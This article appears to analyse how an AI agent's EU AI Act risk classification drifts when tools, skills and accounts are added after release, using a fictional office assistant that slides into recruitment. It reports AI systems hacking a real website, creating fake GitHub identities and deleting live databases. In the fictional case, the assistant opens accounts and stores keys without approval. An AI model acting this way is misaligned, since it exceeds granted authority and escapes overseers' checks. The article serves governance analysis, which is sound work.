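# Keeping an AI agent's risk assessment valid when its tools and accounts change in use

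## What a risk assessment at release covers

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal by using tools, with little human involvement. Companies already use agents to answer customers, process invoices, write software and schedule meetings. Before an agent goes on sale, the organisations behind it usually assess its risk, meaning the combined probability and severity of harm. This release-time assessment covers what the version about to be released can do at that moment and what the organisations intend it for. Afterwards, users or the agent itself can connect more tools, software and accounts without anyone releasing a new version. Anyone relying on the assessment then needs to know whether it still describes the agent in use.

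### The parts of an agent

Most agents now on the market run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write text in response to instructions. A model alone can draft an email but cannot send it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides the software around the model into a harness and a scaffold. The harness runs a loop in which the model proposes a step, the harness turns that text into an action, and the result goes back to the model to inform its next proposal. The scaffold connects the model to particular tools, to memory and to other services. A harness can also include checkpoints where a person has to approve an action, so two agents on the same model may differ greatly in how much they do unattended. Reid and colleagues use "plans" to mean only that an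 agent produces output that would count as planning if a person had produced it.

A tool is any software function that an agent can call, such as a search, a database query, a payment or a program it runs. Stein (2026) sorts tools by their direct effect in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending a message. Together, an agent's tools define its action space, the set of actions it can take in the world. Stein distinguishes the action space from autonomy, which depends on the system's configuration, and from the ability to pursue long and complicated goals, which depends on the model and its memory.

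Many tools do little without an account, meaning an identity on a service and the password, key or token that lets the agent act there. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's files on Google Drive if the user enables a dedicated Drive tool. If the user supplies credentials, it can also reach them through general tools, using the Google login in a web browser tool or access tokens in a tool for running code.

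*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) puts these parts into an informal formula:

A = (M, T, E, P)

Here A is the agent, M the language model, T the set of tools, E the environment in which the agent's actions run, and P the agent's authority and privileges, including its accounts. A calendar tool poses a different risk when its account can only view entries than when the account can delete them. In this framework, security risks arise when P exceeds the minimum that the task requires and the surplus authority passes through tool calls, particularly when untrusted text, such as a web page with hidden instructions, influences what the agent does. Two agents can share M and still differ in almost everything that determines how much damage they can do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes the same point using "affordances" to mean resources such as internet access or the ability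 to run code. A system's capabilities have some absolute limit, but how close it gets to that limit depends partly on its affordances.

### Who makes, sells and uses the agent

The most detailed rules for such systems are in the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the term has no legal definition, but that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are enough to cover agents. It also describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary.

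The Act separates the model from the system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. An agent built on another company's model therefore gives regulators two objects to deal with, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out, and different organisations may answer for each. The model developer trains the model. The provider puts the finished system, here the agent, on the market under its own name, and the deployer uses it under its own authority for professional purposes. One company can hold more than one of these roles. (In the Act the model developer is also a "provider", of a model, which causes some confusion.)

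Companies that make the tools usually hold none of these roles. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes this as perhaps the hardest part of dividing responsibility, because the tools are central to an agent's risks but the Act reaches their makers mainly through contracts with providers of high-risk systems.

### Why assess a fixed version before release

European product-safety law normally relies on judging a product before it goes on sale. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) describe a general rule that businesses may put only safe consumer goods, including apps and chatbots, on the market. A manufacturer must assess the risks a product could pose under normal or reasonably foreseeable use and design the product to deal with them. Doing this before the first sale makes sense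 because the manufacturer can still change the design cheaply and nobody outside the company has yet been harmed.

Lawmakers extended this method to high-risk AI systems, which fall under the AI Act's strictest rules for permitted systems because of their intended purpose or their role in a regulated product. Before placing such a system on the market, a provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. The *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, describes two versions. In the first, which applies to recruitment systems among others, the provider does the assessment itself. It verifies that its quality management meets the Act's standard, checks the technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that the design process and the plans for later monitoring match that documentation.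 In the second, an outside inspection body examines the documentation, may demand further tests or run its own, and issues a certificate. Neither version is compulsory yet, because the high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Model developers separately assess the model itself. The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice for the most capable general-purpose models, and developers who follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the Act. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, a developer identifies the risks, tests the model (also with tools and scaffolding), estimates the possible harm and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The decision must include a safety margin for uncertainty and for later improvements in capability. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards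 and repeat the assessment. Here too, it is practical to act early, because a developer can withhold a model before release but cannot recall every copy that people have downloaded.

A fixed version gives the assessor something definite to test, and a test result means little unless the assessor can say what was tested. Under the AI Act, an inspection body's certificate must contain the data needed to identify the system. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the conformity assessment sets a baseline for judging later whether the system is still the same one. The baseline consists of the intended purpose and the requirements for proper functioning. Ferrario gives the example of a hospital triage system. After an outbreak changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, while the hospital's own engineers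 modify it through an interface that the provider does not oversee. The provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians think it has become a different one and want a full re-assessment, although its accuracy has held steady. Without a record of the certified version, neither side would have a baseline for judging the changes.

Release also determines who is responsible and from when. Under Recital 79, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, one specific person or organisation, the provider, takes responsibility for placing a high-risk system on the market, whether or not it designed the system, so buyers and authorities know whom to contact. The European Commission's text of Article 3 defines "placing on the market" as first making the system available in the Union, which gives release a specific date. The first assessment covers changes made during development, before that date,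 but may no longer hold after later changes.

### The same model with other tools

A kettle or a toy changes little for years after its risks are assessed. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act rests on a similar tacit assumption, that an AI system's boundaries can be defined at deployment and its risks stay relatively stable afterwards. This assumption fits agents badly because their risks depend on their operating environments, tools and permissions. New affordances often bring new risks, which may have little to do with the provider's intended purpose.

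Stein gives some evidence for this concern. Agents in commercial use have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, which they could do because they had tools for irreversible actions. Such tools are also becoming more common. Stein collected 177,436 public agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, and over that period action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use. This is a large shift, though Stein measured use by download counts, which don't show how often agents called the tools.

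People whose agents accept outside tools can also add tools that the provider has not yet built in. On 5 December 2024, a developer published an unofficial Google Calendar tool for agents that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools. Anthropic and OpenAI added ready-made calendar tools to their own assistants later, in April and August 2025 respectively.

Under the European Commission's text of Recital 128 of the AI Act, a high-risk system counts as new, and needs a new conformity assessment, when its intended purpose changes or when another change may affect its compliance. This rule only helps if someone notices the change and recognises what kind it is, and it only covers systems that are already high-risk. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) argues that there is a deeper fault, because the Act specifies neither how confident anyone should be in a conformity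 assessment nor how long its result holds. This is a little too sweeping, since an inspection body's certificate may state conditions for its validity. The paper proposes a claim with a stated confidence and an expiry date, and treats every change to the recorded configuration as a substantial modification. That would catch the dangerous additions, but also many trivial ones.

The model developer's tests fill part of the gap. The Code of Practice asks for tests with tools attached, and a developer that tests a model with powerful tools learns something about agents that acquire such tools later. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that model developers cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only in a particular combination of agent software, tools and surroundings.

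### The worked example

In a fictional case, a provider sells a company an AI agent that works as an office assistant. The provider's terms exclude high-risk uses. At release, the assistant has one account and four tools, which let it read and write calendar entries, search documents, read mail and search the web. It changes four times over the next weeks.

| When | Who makes the change | What the agent gains | Tools | Tools with write access to other systems | Accounts |
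|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Provider | Calendar (with write access), document search, mail reading, web search | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Change 1, day 10 | The company's HR department | The applicant-tracking system, with write access and a second account | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Change 2, day 25 | The agent | A CV-ranking service that it found in a public tool registry | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Change 3, day 32 | The agent | A script that it wrote and saved, which picks interviewees | 7 | 2 | 2 |
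| Change 4, day 40 | The agent | An outside scheduling service that it can write to, with an account that it opened and a key that it stored | 8 | 3 | 3 |

In the provider's own judgment, the assistant is not a high-risk system at release and needs no conformity assessment. The provider's risk assessment at release covers the four original tools and the one account.

By day 40 the provider has released nothing new and M is unchanged, but T has doubled and P has grown from one account to three. Nannini and colleagues hold that the rules that apply to an agent depend on its field of work, the kind of external actions it performs and whose rights those actions affect, not on its internal architecture. All three of these have changed for the assistant. It has moved from general office work to recruitment, it can alter applicants' records as well as colleagues' calendars, and the people with most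 at stake are now job applicants outside the company. Nannini and colleagues describe a typical agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and schedules interviews, and they class it as high-risk.

The model developer's assessment is unlikely to have covered a script that wrongly passes over a qualified applicant, because this falls under none of the four risks that the Code of Practice requires every developer of a model with systemic risk to examine. Those risks are loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

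Together, the changes form a chain in which the applicant-tracking system can supply CVs, the ranking service can rank them, the script can use the ranking to choose interviewees, and the scheduling service can send the invitations. Some of the changes look minor when considered separately, because a ranking service does nothing to applicants until it has CVs to rank, and a scheduling service alone only books meetings.

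## Listing the ways an agent can gain tools and accounts in use

Of the assistant's four changes, only the HR department's began with a person's decision. An assessor who watches only for new releases would miss all four. Agents can change in seven ways, and the answers in the table depend partly on settings.

| Route | Who decides | Does a person approve? | Does the change outlast the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
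| The provider ships an update | Provider | Often the update as a whole, rarely each addition | Yes |
| The deployer connects a tool | Deployer | Yes | Yes, until someone removes it |
| The agent finds a tool in a registry | Agent | Sometimes only when a service needs a login | Varies, and the login may last longer than the tool |
| The agent installs a package or skill | Agent or user | Only if the agent needs permission to run the command | Usually |
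| The agent writes a tool | Agent | Usually not | Only if the agent saves it |
| The agent obtains an account or key | Agent, often at a user's request | Before, after or never | Until the account closes or the key expires |
| Memory changes how the agent uses its tools | Agent | Optional in some products | Yes |

### Access, ability and behaviour

Each route can change an agent's access, ability or behaviour. Access is the agent's tools, its accounts and what those accounts permit (T and P in the earlier formula). Ability is what the agent can do with that access. Behaviour is what it tends to do when it could take several actions.

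An agent can become more capable while its access stays the same. *EvoTER* (2026) describes an agent for physical tasks whose model and set of tools are fixed, but whose library of skills changes between attempts. These skills are written procedures that explain when to use a tool, how to work out its inputs, how to check the result and how to recover from failure. A list of the agent's tools would not show changes to its skills.

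An agent's behaviour can also change without any new tool. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated a credit-screening agent that edited its own rules after a regulator changed its interpretation of the law. When the system accepted any edit that reduced the errors visible in recent cases, the agent came to miss more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged in 49 of 90 runs. When each edit had to pass a stricter test, none of the 144 accepted edits increased the error on cases kept aside for checking. Akhtyamov used a simple rule-following program in place of a language model, so the result shows how this drift can arise but is weak evidence of how often it happens in real agents.

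A change in access alone can make the same conduct far more harmful. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a testing company found that in one case OpenAI's models, which had internet access by mistake, broke into a real website that shared its name with the fictional company in the exercise. Without internet access, the same attack could not have reached a real website.

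### Updates and tools that people connect

A deployer may choose when to install a provider's update without seeing everything it adds. Hermes, an agent from the company Nous Research, comes with a set of ready-made skills. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, each update adds any skills the company has bundled since. Users can opt out of later additions, but this doesn't remove the existing skills.

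An update can also change the approval settings an assessment relied on. *Skill Workshop*, a third-party guide to the agent OpenClaw, describes a test version from October 2026 that removes the option to review each skill before the agent can use it. If a user had chosen that option, a repair command run when they upgrade turns off background learning. (OpenClaw's *Self-learning* still lists the option, so the company may have kept or restored it.) Turning learning off is the cautious choice, but the setting the assessor recorded no longer applies. Akhtyamov points out that the same agent software can also behave differently after the model developer updates the hosted model it uses.

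A deployer usually connects a tool by naming a server in the agent's configuration. A server here is a program that offers one or more tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, lets the deployer add a list of permitted tools. An agent connected to GitHub, a code-sharing site, might then be able only to list and create bug reports there.

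Broader approvals are just as easy to write. An example in Anthropic's *Scale to many tools with tool search* uses a wildcard, which matches any name, to approve all of a server's tools in advance. The wildcard would also match a tool that the server's owner adds a year later. In that case, a person would have approved the connection, but nobody at the company would have looked at the new tool.

### Tools that the agent finds or installs

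Some agents can find and add tools during a conversation. Docker's *Dynamic MCP* describes an experimental feature, on by default, that gives the agent tools to search Docker's catalogue of servers, add a server and configure it. The agent can then call the new server's tools without a restart. The added server disappears when the session ends. Docker builds and signs every server in the catalogue and runs it in an isolated container, which reduces the danger from malicious software. But even a well-made server can give the agent access that nobody assessed.

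A login can remain available after an agent stops using the tool that needed it. The feature in Docker's *MCP Catalog Tool* lets an agent search for an outside service, such as the payment company Stripe, and enable it during a task. A person has to approve this only if the service requires a login. The computer stores the login token and later runs reuse it, so one approval may cover tasks the person never had in mind. Deployers can limit the agent's choices with lists of allowed and blocked servers.

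Tool search in Anthropic's software lets an agent choose among up to 10,000 tools that someone has already registered, so it leaves the agent's access unchanged. By default, each search loads at most five tools. An assessor who reads that an agent "searches for tools" therefore needs to know who controls the catalogue and whether it can grow.

Installing a skill copies someone else's work into the agent's files. OpenClaw's *Skills* describes commands that search ClawHub, a public registry, and save a chosen skill in the agent's workspace. The agent loads it at its next session. Either a person or an agent with permission can run these commands. One ready-made skill, *clawhub*, contains instructions for agents to use the registry when they need new skills "on the fly".

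OpenClaw advises users to treat other people's skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them, but nobody does so when an agent installs a skill unattended. Screening by the registry, ClawHub, is only a partial substitute. Unit 42, a security research team, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked, even after it added two scanners. A skill can also come with access, since OpenClaw can supply the keys it needs. Coding agents face a similar problem with packages, which are ready-made code for use in other programs. Nannini and colleagues include package managers, which download packages, among the systems these agents connect to.

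### Tools that the agent writes

An agent that can run code can also make its own tools. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, distinguishes agents that write a tool when existing ones fail from agents that explore and build up a stock of tools without a fixed list of tasks. *Unifying Dynamic Tool Creation and Cross-Task Experience Sharing through Cognitive Memory Architecture* (2025) describes one system that makes tools. The agent writes code, runs it in a sandbox (an isolated environment), reads the errors and revises the code until it works. It then packages the code as a tool and saves it in a repository for later tasks. Only the agent and the sandbox are involved in this process, so a person sees the tool only if the deployer adds a review.

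Research systems differ in how long they keep such tools. The agent in *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) reuses its code within one task but does not keep a library of tools for the next. The system in *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) merges, sorts and prunes its stored tools in the background, so its set of tools can change even when the agent is not working on a task.

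Some agents already write their own tools routinely. In *CUAWright* (2026), an agent running the model GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one code file in 84.8% of the tasks in OSWorld 2, a benchmark of computer work. It created 776 executable files and used 24.7% of them more than once, so most were disposable. These figures don't show whether any file survived into another task. To find out whether a given agent's files do, the assessor has to check whether its workspace is empty at the start of each task.

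Docker offers an early version of the same idea but does not yet consider it reliable. The agent writes a small program that combines tools from several servers, and the program becomes a new tool for the rest of the session. The program can reach the outside world only through those servers' tools, so it extends what the agent can do without giving the agent access to anything new.

### Accounts and keys

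Until recently, a person normally had to fill in a form to open an account. Cloudflare (2026), which hosts and protects websites, has removed most of this work in a scheme with Stripe. For example, a user signs in to Stripe and asks the agent for a website. The agent chooses a service from a catalogue, and Stripe confirms the user's identity to Cloudflare. If the user has no account, Cloudflare opens one and returns a token that the agent can use to buy a web address and publish the site. The account remains after the agent has finished. A person must accept Cloudflare's terms, and Stripe limits the agent's spending to $100 a month per provider by default.

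Some services let an agent start before anyone confirms who is behind it. WorkOS's *Agent Registration with Auth.md* (2026) proposes a file that a website can publish to tell agents how to register. In one version, the service immediately issues a credential with limited permissions. The user can later confirm it with a six-digit code, which links the credential to that person and expands the agent's permissions. In August, WorkOS announced that it had built the protocol into its login product (*Agent Registration*, 2026).

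Agents can also open accounts without an official sign-up route for agents, so an assessor cannot treat the lack of one as a barrier. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), models created fake identities on GitHub, which Axios reports was against GitHub's terms. AISI had given the models open internet access and turned off some of the developers' safety filters, so the tests do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

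### Memory and learned procedures

An agent may keep the same tools and accounts but learn to use them differently. OpenClaw's self-learning feature, which is on by default, reviews a conversation in the background once the model has run ten times in it since the last review and the agent has been idle for 30 seconds. The review can only edit skills, and it makes at most one change, for instance after a user has corrected the agent's method. The change takes effect immediately, and later sessions load it.

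OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* describes an earlier design that showed the user a draft first, because a user can ignore one bad answer, but a bad skill can affect future work. This concern applies equally to the new default. Users can undo a change only if they notice it, and by default OpenClaw sends no notice to messaging apps. Hermes also lets the agent create, edit and delete skills freely unless the user turns on an approval setting. It stores short facts separately, in a memory that is always in the model's input.

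The research system *ToolSelf* (2026) gives the agent a tool for updating its own configuration during a task, including its current sub-goal, strategy and toolbox. In such a system, a change of strategy can lead the agent to change which tools it has access to.

### Finding the routes open to an agent

Nannini and colleagues consider the provider's basic compliance task to be an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. To cover later changes, the assessor also has to find out what the agent could add. A list of software components is a poor guide to this. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, note that such a list may show that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether it can send an email outside the company without approval. Their format records access to code, browsers and networks, the scope of credentials and the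 points at which a person must approve an action. Five checks based on these permissions reveal most of the ways an agent can gain tools and accounts.

| What to check | What to look for | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Registry access | Functions that search for and add tools, installation commands, lists of allowed sources | Finding tools, installing skills |
| Permission to run code | A command line or code interpreter, and whether saved files survive the task | Installing packages, writing tools |
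| Network access | Which outside addresses the agent can reach, and whether it can send data to them | Using outside services, downloading code |
| Write access to its own configuration | Permission to edit the tool list, skills, memory or approval settings | Keeping new tools, changing how it uses old ones |
| Power to sign up for services | A browser that can submit forms, access to email, a payment method, a login that other services accept | Obtaining accounts and keys |

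The permissions matter most in combination. An agent that can run code and reach the open internet may be able to download a package even if the deployer has disabled its registry search. If it can also write to its own configuration, it may be able to keep what it downloaded.

The assessor should test these permissions on the installed agent, because a setting may protect less than its name suggests. Hermes can load skills from a shared folder outside its own directory, but Nous Research warns that the agent can still change them if the operating system lets it write to that folder. In OpenClaw, turning off self-learning stops the background reviews, but the agent can still create a skill when a user asks. The provider's updates and the deployer's changes need separate checks, because they can happen even if the agent has none of the five permissions. Dutta and Moharir also count wider permissions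 and the removal of an approval step as changes in an agent's authority, although neither adds a tool.

### The routes behind the assistant's changes

In change 1, the deployer connected a tool that gave the assistant access to applicants' records and a second account. The assistant keeps both until someone disconnects them. A person chose to make this change, but someone in HR may have had no reason to know that the provider's terms exclude high-risk uses.

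In change 2, the assistant found the CV-ranking service in a public registry. The service was still connected on day 40, so the assistant's harness must be saving such additions between sessions, unlike Docker's session-only feature. The assistant still had two tools with write access, but it could now rank applicants and send their CVs to an outside service that nobody at the company had chosen.

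The script in change 3 gave the assistant a new ability by turning a ranking into a choice of interviewees, though it added no access. It may also have changed the assistant's behaviour, because a saved script can repeat the same mistake for every applicant, whereas an agent that chooses afresh each time might make scattered mistakes.

Change 4 combined two routes, because the assistant both connected an outside scheduling service and opened an account there. The stored key lets it return in later tasks. Its original mail-reading tool may have helped, since many services confirm a new account by emailing a code or link. The tool could therefore help the assistant pass a check meant for a person, although at release it looked like only a way to read messages.

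The assessor could have found most of this on release day. None of the four original tools can add a service, run a script or store a key, so the harness must have supplied those functions, which are missing from the count of four. Provider updates, installed packages or skills, and memory could also change the assistant. Suppose a manager twice corrects the assistant for inviting applicants with a career gap, and it remembers this as a preference. Its tools and accounts would be the same as in the day-40 row of the table, but different people would get interviews.

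## Stating the intended purpose and the risk class

An agent's risk class under the AI Act depends on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider states for it. Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that agents are not automatically high-risk. Comparatively few duties apply to an assistant that books meetings, but if the same assistant is meant to rank job applicants, its provider will need a conformity assessment once the high-risk rules apply. To tell whether a new tool has changed an agent's class, an assessor needs a written purpose to compare the tool with.

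### Two routes to high risk

Article 6 of the Act sets out two routes to high-risk status. Under the first, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

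The second route is Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The system's purpose must include one of the listed uses; working in one of the areas is not enough. An office agent is much more likely to become high-risk by this route than by the first. Point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, particularly for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

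The most detailed official interpretation of these rules is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. According to the draft, only the intended purpose determines whether a system falls under Annex III. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk class just by requiring a person to approve every ranking, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider must classify the system before release, so it can be high-risk before anyone uses it.

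### The exemption for minor tasks

A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk class. Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt it if it is intended to do any one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
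- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

The European Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly, because the exemption is for systems that do not materially influence a decision. Converting CVs into one file format and sorting degrees into standard categories are preparation, but scoring a CV or labelling a document "useful" or "less useful" involves a judgment that may affect the outcome. A system may supply an official with the relevant legal provisions, but it loses the exemption if it recommends how to decide the case.

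A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their reliability, behaviour or performance at work. Most tools that judge job candidates do this, so they don't qualify for the exemption.

Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must document their reasons before release and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can later overrule them. But these duties apply only when a system has a listed use and its provider claims the exemption. The provider of the office assistant believes its product has no listed use, so it need not document or register anything under this rule. Providers may therefore keep the poorest records of their reasoning for the agents they consider most harmless.

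### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for systems in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Council of the EU approved the amendment on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that give providers who follow them a presumption of compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published so far, on quality management.

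Under Article 111(2), the rules apply to most systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after a cut-off date, which the Commission's draft gives as 2 August 2026, the original start date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The draft does not explain whether an agent's design changes when a customer connects a tool. A provider hoping to rely on this exemption should at least keep a record of the design on the cut-off date.

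The consultation on the guidelines closed on 23 July, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to do so by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guide predicts, however, that national authorities will start from the Commission's reading, and it advises providers that classify their systems differently to keep their reasons on file. This is sensible advice even though the text may change.

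### Reading the purpose across all the provider's materials

Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The evidence for this use comes from the instructions, the sales and promotional materials, the provider's statements and the technical documentation. The European Commission also counts contracts, terms of service and usage policies as evidence. A new advertisement could therefore change an agent's risk class even if the software stays the same.

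Many agents are sold as helpers for almost any kind of work. If the provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, and the whole system then counts as high-risk. This applies particularly when the high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

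Providers can exclude high-risk uses, but a sentence in the terms of service is not enough if the examples or marketing promote them. The limits must be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials". For instance, a provider could not exclude recruitment in its terms while promoting the agent on its website as a way to shortlist job candidates.

In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper concludes that the draft in effect presumes broadly marketed systems to be high-risk. It notes that many providers of general-purpose tools advertise them for HR, recruitment and legal research, and that the bar for excluding such uses may be high. This seems right. The firm is less convincing when it argues that users define a general-purpose tool's intended purpose by choosing what to do with it, because Article 3(12)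 refers to the provider's intention. A user who puts the tool to a high-risk use may take on a provider's duties, but that is because the user has modified the intended purpose, so the tool must already have had one.

The draft also affects the boundary between intended purpose and misuse. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose. Yet when a system is presented in broad terms, the Commission treats the foreseeability of a use as a reason to include it in the purpose. These positions are consistent only if the provider's own materials determine whether a foreseeable use is a purpose or a misuse. For example, recruitment is a misuse of an assistant if its provider has clearly and consistently excluded it, but may be part of the purpose of an identical assistant whose provider never mentioned it.

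### Judging linked agents together

A provider might try to avoid the high-risk class by dividing a recruitment system into one agent that sorts CVs, another that compares them and a third that books interviews. Under the European Commission's draft, all three would count as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The draft explicitly applies this rule to agents that carry out linked actions. A component can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the part that influences the decision.

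The draft is inconsistent about how widely this rule applies. In one paragraph, it covers linked actions that together serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. A later paragraph could be read as denying the exemption to any component of an agentic system, whatever the system is for. That paragraph cites an earlier one for support, but the number it gives is for a passage about sole traders and companies. The later paragraph was probably meant to repeat the narrower rule, and the final version should make this clear.

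Even the narrower rule leaves a problem for agents that add their own tools. It works well when a company designed the chain, because the design is evidence of what the company intended, but there may be no such evidence if the agent assembled the chain.

### An agent with no assessed baseline

The AI Act's method of comparing a changed system with an assessed one does not work in the same way for a general-purpose system, which usually has no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. Daniel Schnurr examines this problem in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the paper's series.

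Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its employees. Its HR staff still rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Nobody decided to introduce an AI recruitment system, and Schnurr considers it unclear whether the company now has one. He warns that a low threshold for saying it does could turn many ordinary deployers into providers of high-risk systems.

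In another version, the provider adds planning and the use of outside tools. The agent might then contribute to a high-risk purpose that nobody deployed it for. Article 25(1)(c) covers people who modify the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, but Schnurr argues that it fits poorly when the purpose emerges from the agent's own behaviour. He wants the Commission to explain how the rule applies to such agents and to systems that drift into high-risk work through staff's everyday actions.

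The draft guidelines already resolve part of this. They would probably not classify a tool as high-risk if it displays an applicant's unaltered employment history, but a tool that produces competence profiles which affect the shortlist would be high-risk. Some of the comparisons in Schnurr's example would therefore be high-risk, while a plain summary might not be. The draft would also leave fewer agents without a baseline, because a provider that markets a system broadly and fails to exclude high-risk uses would need a conformity assessment before release.

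The remaining problem is with agents whose providers have properly excluded high-risk uses. Nobody has had to test them against the high-risk requirements, and they may depart from their stated purpose without anyone deciding that they should.

### Whether a fixed purpose can fit an agent

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that the Act's foundational flaw is its reliance on a static intended purpose. An agent finds new ways to reach its objective while it runs, so its developer cannot foresee the steps it will take. They conclude that neither intended purpose nor reasonably foreseeable misuse, as the Act uses them, suits such a system. The European Commission, by contrast, accepts the existing definitions and would apply the high-risk rules to any agent that meets the usual test.

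The criticism is weaker than it seems, because Annex III lists uses rather than steps. Ranking applicants is a listed use whether the agent does it with a spreadsheet, a script or an outside service, so a provider can rule out ranking people without predicting how an agent might do it. Osmond and Jego themselves support this point in their reply to the UK's data protection regulator, which worries that an agent's purposes could be too wide. They argue that an agent's purpose is strictly bound by its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) and by the tools it is granted. If so, a developer can write the purpose down in advance.

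But this reply depends on people controlling the list of tools. The office assistant added to that list itself, so the bounds of its purpose changed, by Osmond and Jego's own account. Their criticism is much stronger for agents that can extend themselves than for agents in general.

The Commission's position has the opposite weakness, because it establishes that the Act applies to agents but not that an agent's risk class will remain correct. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for systems that adapt after deployment. Its definition of intended purpose makes no such allowance, because it depends on the provider's documents, which stay the same when an agent adds a tool. After change 2, the assistant can rank applicants, but it is still an AI system and its provider's documents still describe office work.

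The Commission might be able to close this gap without a new definition by treating a deployer that knowingly lets an agent continue with a listed use as having adopted that use as a purpose. The guidelines would then also have to cover deployers that don't know about the use but should, including how quickly they are expected to notice it.

### Which change brings the assistant into recruitment

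The table below classifies the assistant's four changes by what they let it do, leaving aside for the moment what anyone intended.

| Change | Considered alone | Combined with the earlier changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Applicant-tracking system | A recruitment use, but possibly exempt if the assistant only files and retrieves records | The same |
| 2. CV-ranking service | High-risk once it has CVs to rank | High-risk |
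| 3. Script that picks interviewees | High-risk | High-risk |
| 4. Outside scheduling service | Exempt if it only arranges interviews | High-risk as part of the chain |

Change 1 takes the assistant into the area of employment, but its risk class still depends on what HR uses it for. The European Commission's examples of exempt systems include one that organises information from CVs in a searchable database and one that acknowledges applications by email. The exemption could apply if HR uses the assistant only for such work, but not if HR also lets it use its write access to mark weak applicants as rejected.

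Change 2, on day 25, clearly moves the agent into the high-risk class. The first high-risk example in the draft's section on recruitment is a tool that ranks candidates for a shortlist. The tool remains high-risk even though recruiters can override its rankings, because they rely on them as a main input. The exemption does not apply, because ranking applicants on their personal data involves evaluating them and so counts as profiling.

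Change 3 extends the assistant's role in the same use. In another of the draft's examples, a system scores applicants' answers and ranks them to determine who gets an interview. The script might be too simple to count as an AI system, for instance if it just takes the top five names, but this hardly matters because the assistant that wrote and runs it is an AI system.

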